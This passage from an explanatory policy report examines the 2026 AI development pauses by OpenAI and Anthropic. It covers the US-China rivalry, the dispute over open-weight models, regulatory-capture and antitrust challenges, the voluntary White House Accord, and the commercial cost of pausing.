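| 7 months | 14 months | 35 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Cutting off the sources makes much more difference when American companies slow down than when they halt. At half speed, they would progress only slightly more slowly than China would without those sources. The controls Amodei wants would therefore give American companies time to be careful, but would also make China less likely to cooperate, judging by Beijing's reaction to the essay.

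Critics raised opposing objections to the argument. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought that any such plan would help Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asked how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and added that if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it is unclear why the United States would still be able to control it.

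American politicians used the same rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable but also stressed staying ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, reports these remarks, and its Chinese experts concluded that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

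Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model of pacing might also apply to competition between the two countries. In the model's middle region, rivals can either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. The public statements made in September gave each country more reason to expect the other to race.

### Open-weight models and the problem of recall

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, a group of companies published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google added their names later. On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo,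 2026).

Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would respond to an AI disaster by calling for more AI to defend against the next one. The alliance did this within a week, though it could cite a real incident in which Hugging Face's defenders had needed a model they could run themselves. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, argued that defenders who cannot "inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure" are at their weakest just when speed matters most.

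The letter was a response to both the break-in and the threat of a US ban, which the break-in made more likely. Axios had reported on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but one that publishes the parameters gives each user a complete copy. It can stop offering downloads, though it has no way to find the existing copies or make their owners delete them. Users can also sometimes remove the safeguards, and a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

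An open-weight developer can therefore cancel its next model, but however alarmed it is, it can't withdraw one it has already released. If an accident reveals a danger after release, the danger remains even if development halts, a situation that Fudenberg and Koh sketched at the end of *Racing to Ruin*.

Perrigo put open models three to six months behind the closed models that attacked Hugging Face. On that estimate, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic can't prevent this by pausing their own training, although a pause gives defenders more time to repair software before even better models arrive.

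Amodei replied to the coalition that he had never called for a ban and would not support one. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release. Once an open model has been released, it can no longer be stopped.

### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged the two companies behind the pauses to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quoted, their appeal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite a similar warning from Horowitz and Doctorow that government intervention could mainly protect established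 firms and their profits.

The charge is plausible because complying doesn't cost less for smaller companies. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a company with Anthropic's recent revenue would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

A coordinated slowdown can also protect the leaders without any regulation. In the four-firm example, no firm lost share when all four halted, which removed the penalty for caution but also kept the largest firm the largest. Siegler (2026) compared the mood of August in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* to a caution flag in motor racing, when the cars must slow down and none may overtake. This suits whoever is in front, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in front in September. Amodei promised in his essay that coordinated pacing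 would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

OpenAI's September halt and Anthropic's November delay have since met part of Sacks's challenge. Neither company waited for a law, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to slow its own work. Amodei's proposed tests would also exempt small developers whose models fall below the threshold.

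The motive for the pauses remains uncertain. Siegler mentioned other possible reasons for the summer slowdown, such as runaway spending before a share sale or a shortage of computing power. A company short of computing power could call an unavoidable delay a safety measure. Both companies also kept asking for regulation after they paused, as Sacks had suspected they would.

Karpf accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the companies police themselves. He thought somebody else should write the rules because of the same self-interest that made Sacks wary of the rules the companies wanted.

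### An antitrust suit and a voluntary accord

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one.

On 18 September, six days after the leaders' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). None of the leaders' statements set a speed, which may make an agreement hard to prove. A company can stop alone without this legal risk, but telling a rival "we will stop if you do" would give the plaintiffs evidence of an agreement. Yet firms would solve a coordination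 problem by making that kind of conditional promise.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are legal, but it would protect companies less firmly than an exemption.

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external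 auditor* (2026).

The Accord covers Google, Meta and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, none of which announced a pause in 2026. Auditors might find problems at these companies that would otherwise stay secret, and a rival might trust an auditor's word more than a press release. However, the six companies it covers include no Chinese developer, and they will have to hire auditors before the minimum standards are due.

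None of these measures requires a company to stop. The Accord is voluntary, and its deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls. A waiver would let companies agree to slow down but would not require them to. If the subscribers won their lawsuit, a joint halt would be harder.

### Sales, users and rankings after the pauses

If the selection argument applied to pauses of this size, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost ground to companies that did not pause. The table compares them with Google. The figures come from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

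| Company | Pauses by the end of November | Leading public model in November | Revenue or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer; next model postponed from November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% on the second |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in summer; 11 days from 20 September | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from over 800 million in October 2025 |
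| Google | None announced | Gemini 4 | 1 billion monthly app users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier |

OpenAI's user numbers grew by up to half in about a year, and those of Google's Gemini app grew by slightly more. One company counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users, and most of the growth may have come before July. The comparison shows no sudden loss of customers, but a small loss could easily go undetected.

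Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, but growth slowed sharply in the third, the quarter of its summer pause. The reported rates imply that revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $6.8 billion in the second. The pause probably caused little of this slowdown, because the company halted some training and tests but kept selling its models. Moving engineers away from new features could have had some effect. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

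Companies rose and fell quickly in the rankings. In August Siegler described Google as having fallen behind again, and by late October it had Gemini 4. Also in October, about three weeks after OpenAI's second halt ended, K3.1 Pro passed all of OpenAI's public models. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model second in its main index. If the pauses lowered OpenAI's ranking, the company recovered within weeks.

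The pauses also can't explain most of China's progress. The gap had shrunk by two to three months by ModelCompare's measure, but OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its training. K3.1 Pro's closest American competitor was also an Anthropic model, not an OpenAI one.

Google and Moonshot may still have gained something, for instance by winning customers who were waiting for a delayed model. Meta, which also carried on, launched a personal agent called Muse, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But OpenAI also launched agents in September, so its pauses did not leave that market to Meta.

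### From weeks to years

According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. When a company pauses training, most of the harm comes later, because customers don't notice the delay until they would have been using the model. Anthropic's November delay will therefore affect its sales some time in 2027, if at all.

Even a six-week pause could be expensive for a company growing this fast. If revenue would otherwise rise by 47% every quarter, and a pause delays all of that growth by its own length, then revenue on any given day afterward would be about 16% lower after a six-week pause than without one, and about 79% lower after a year-long pause. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because growth will probably slow and existing models keep earning money during a pause.

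A halt of several years would outlast every estimate of the American lead, including Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months, and leave the halted company selling models that people could match with free downloads. Staff and investors can wait out a pause of weeks, but many would leave during a halt of years for companies that had kept working.

Anthropic would also still have bills to pay during a halt. In a November filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company could use some of the computers to serve existing customers, but it signed those contracts expecting to grow, and a long halt might bankrupt it even if every rival halted too.
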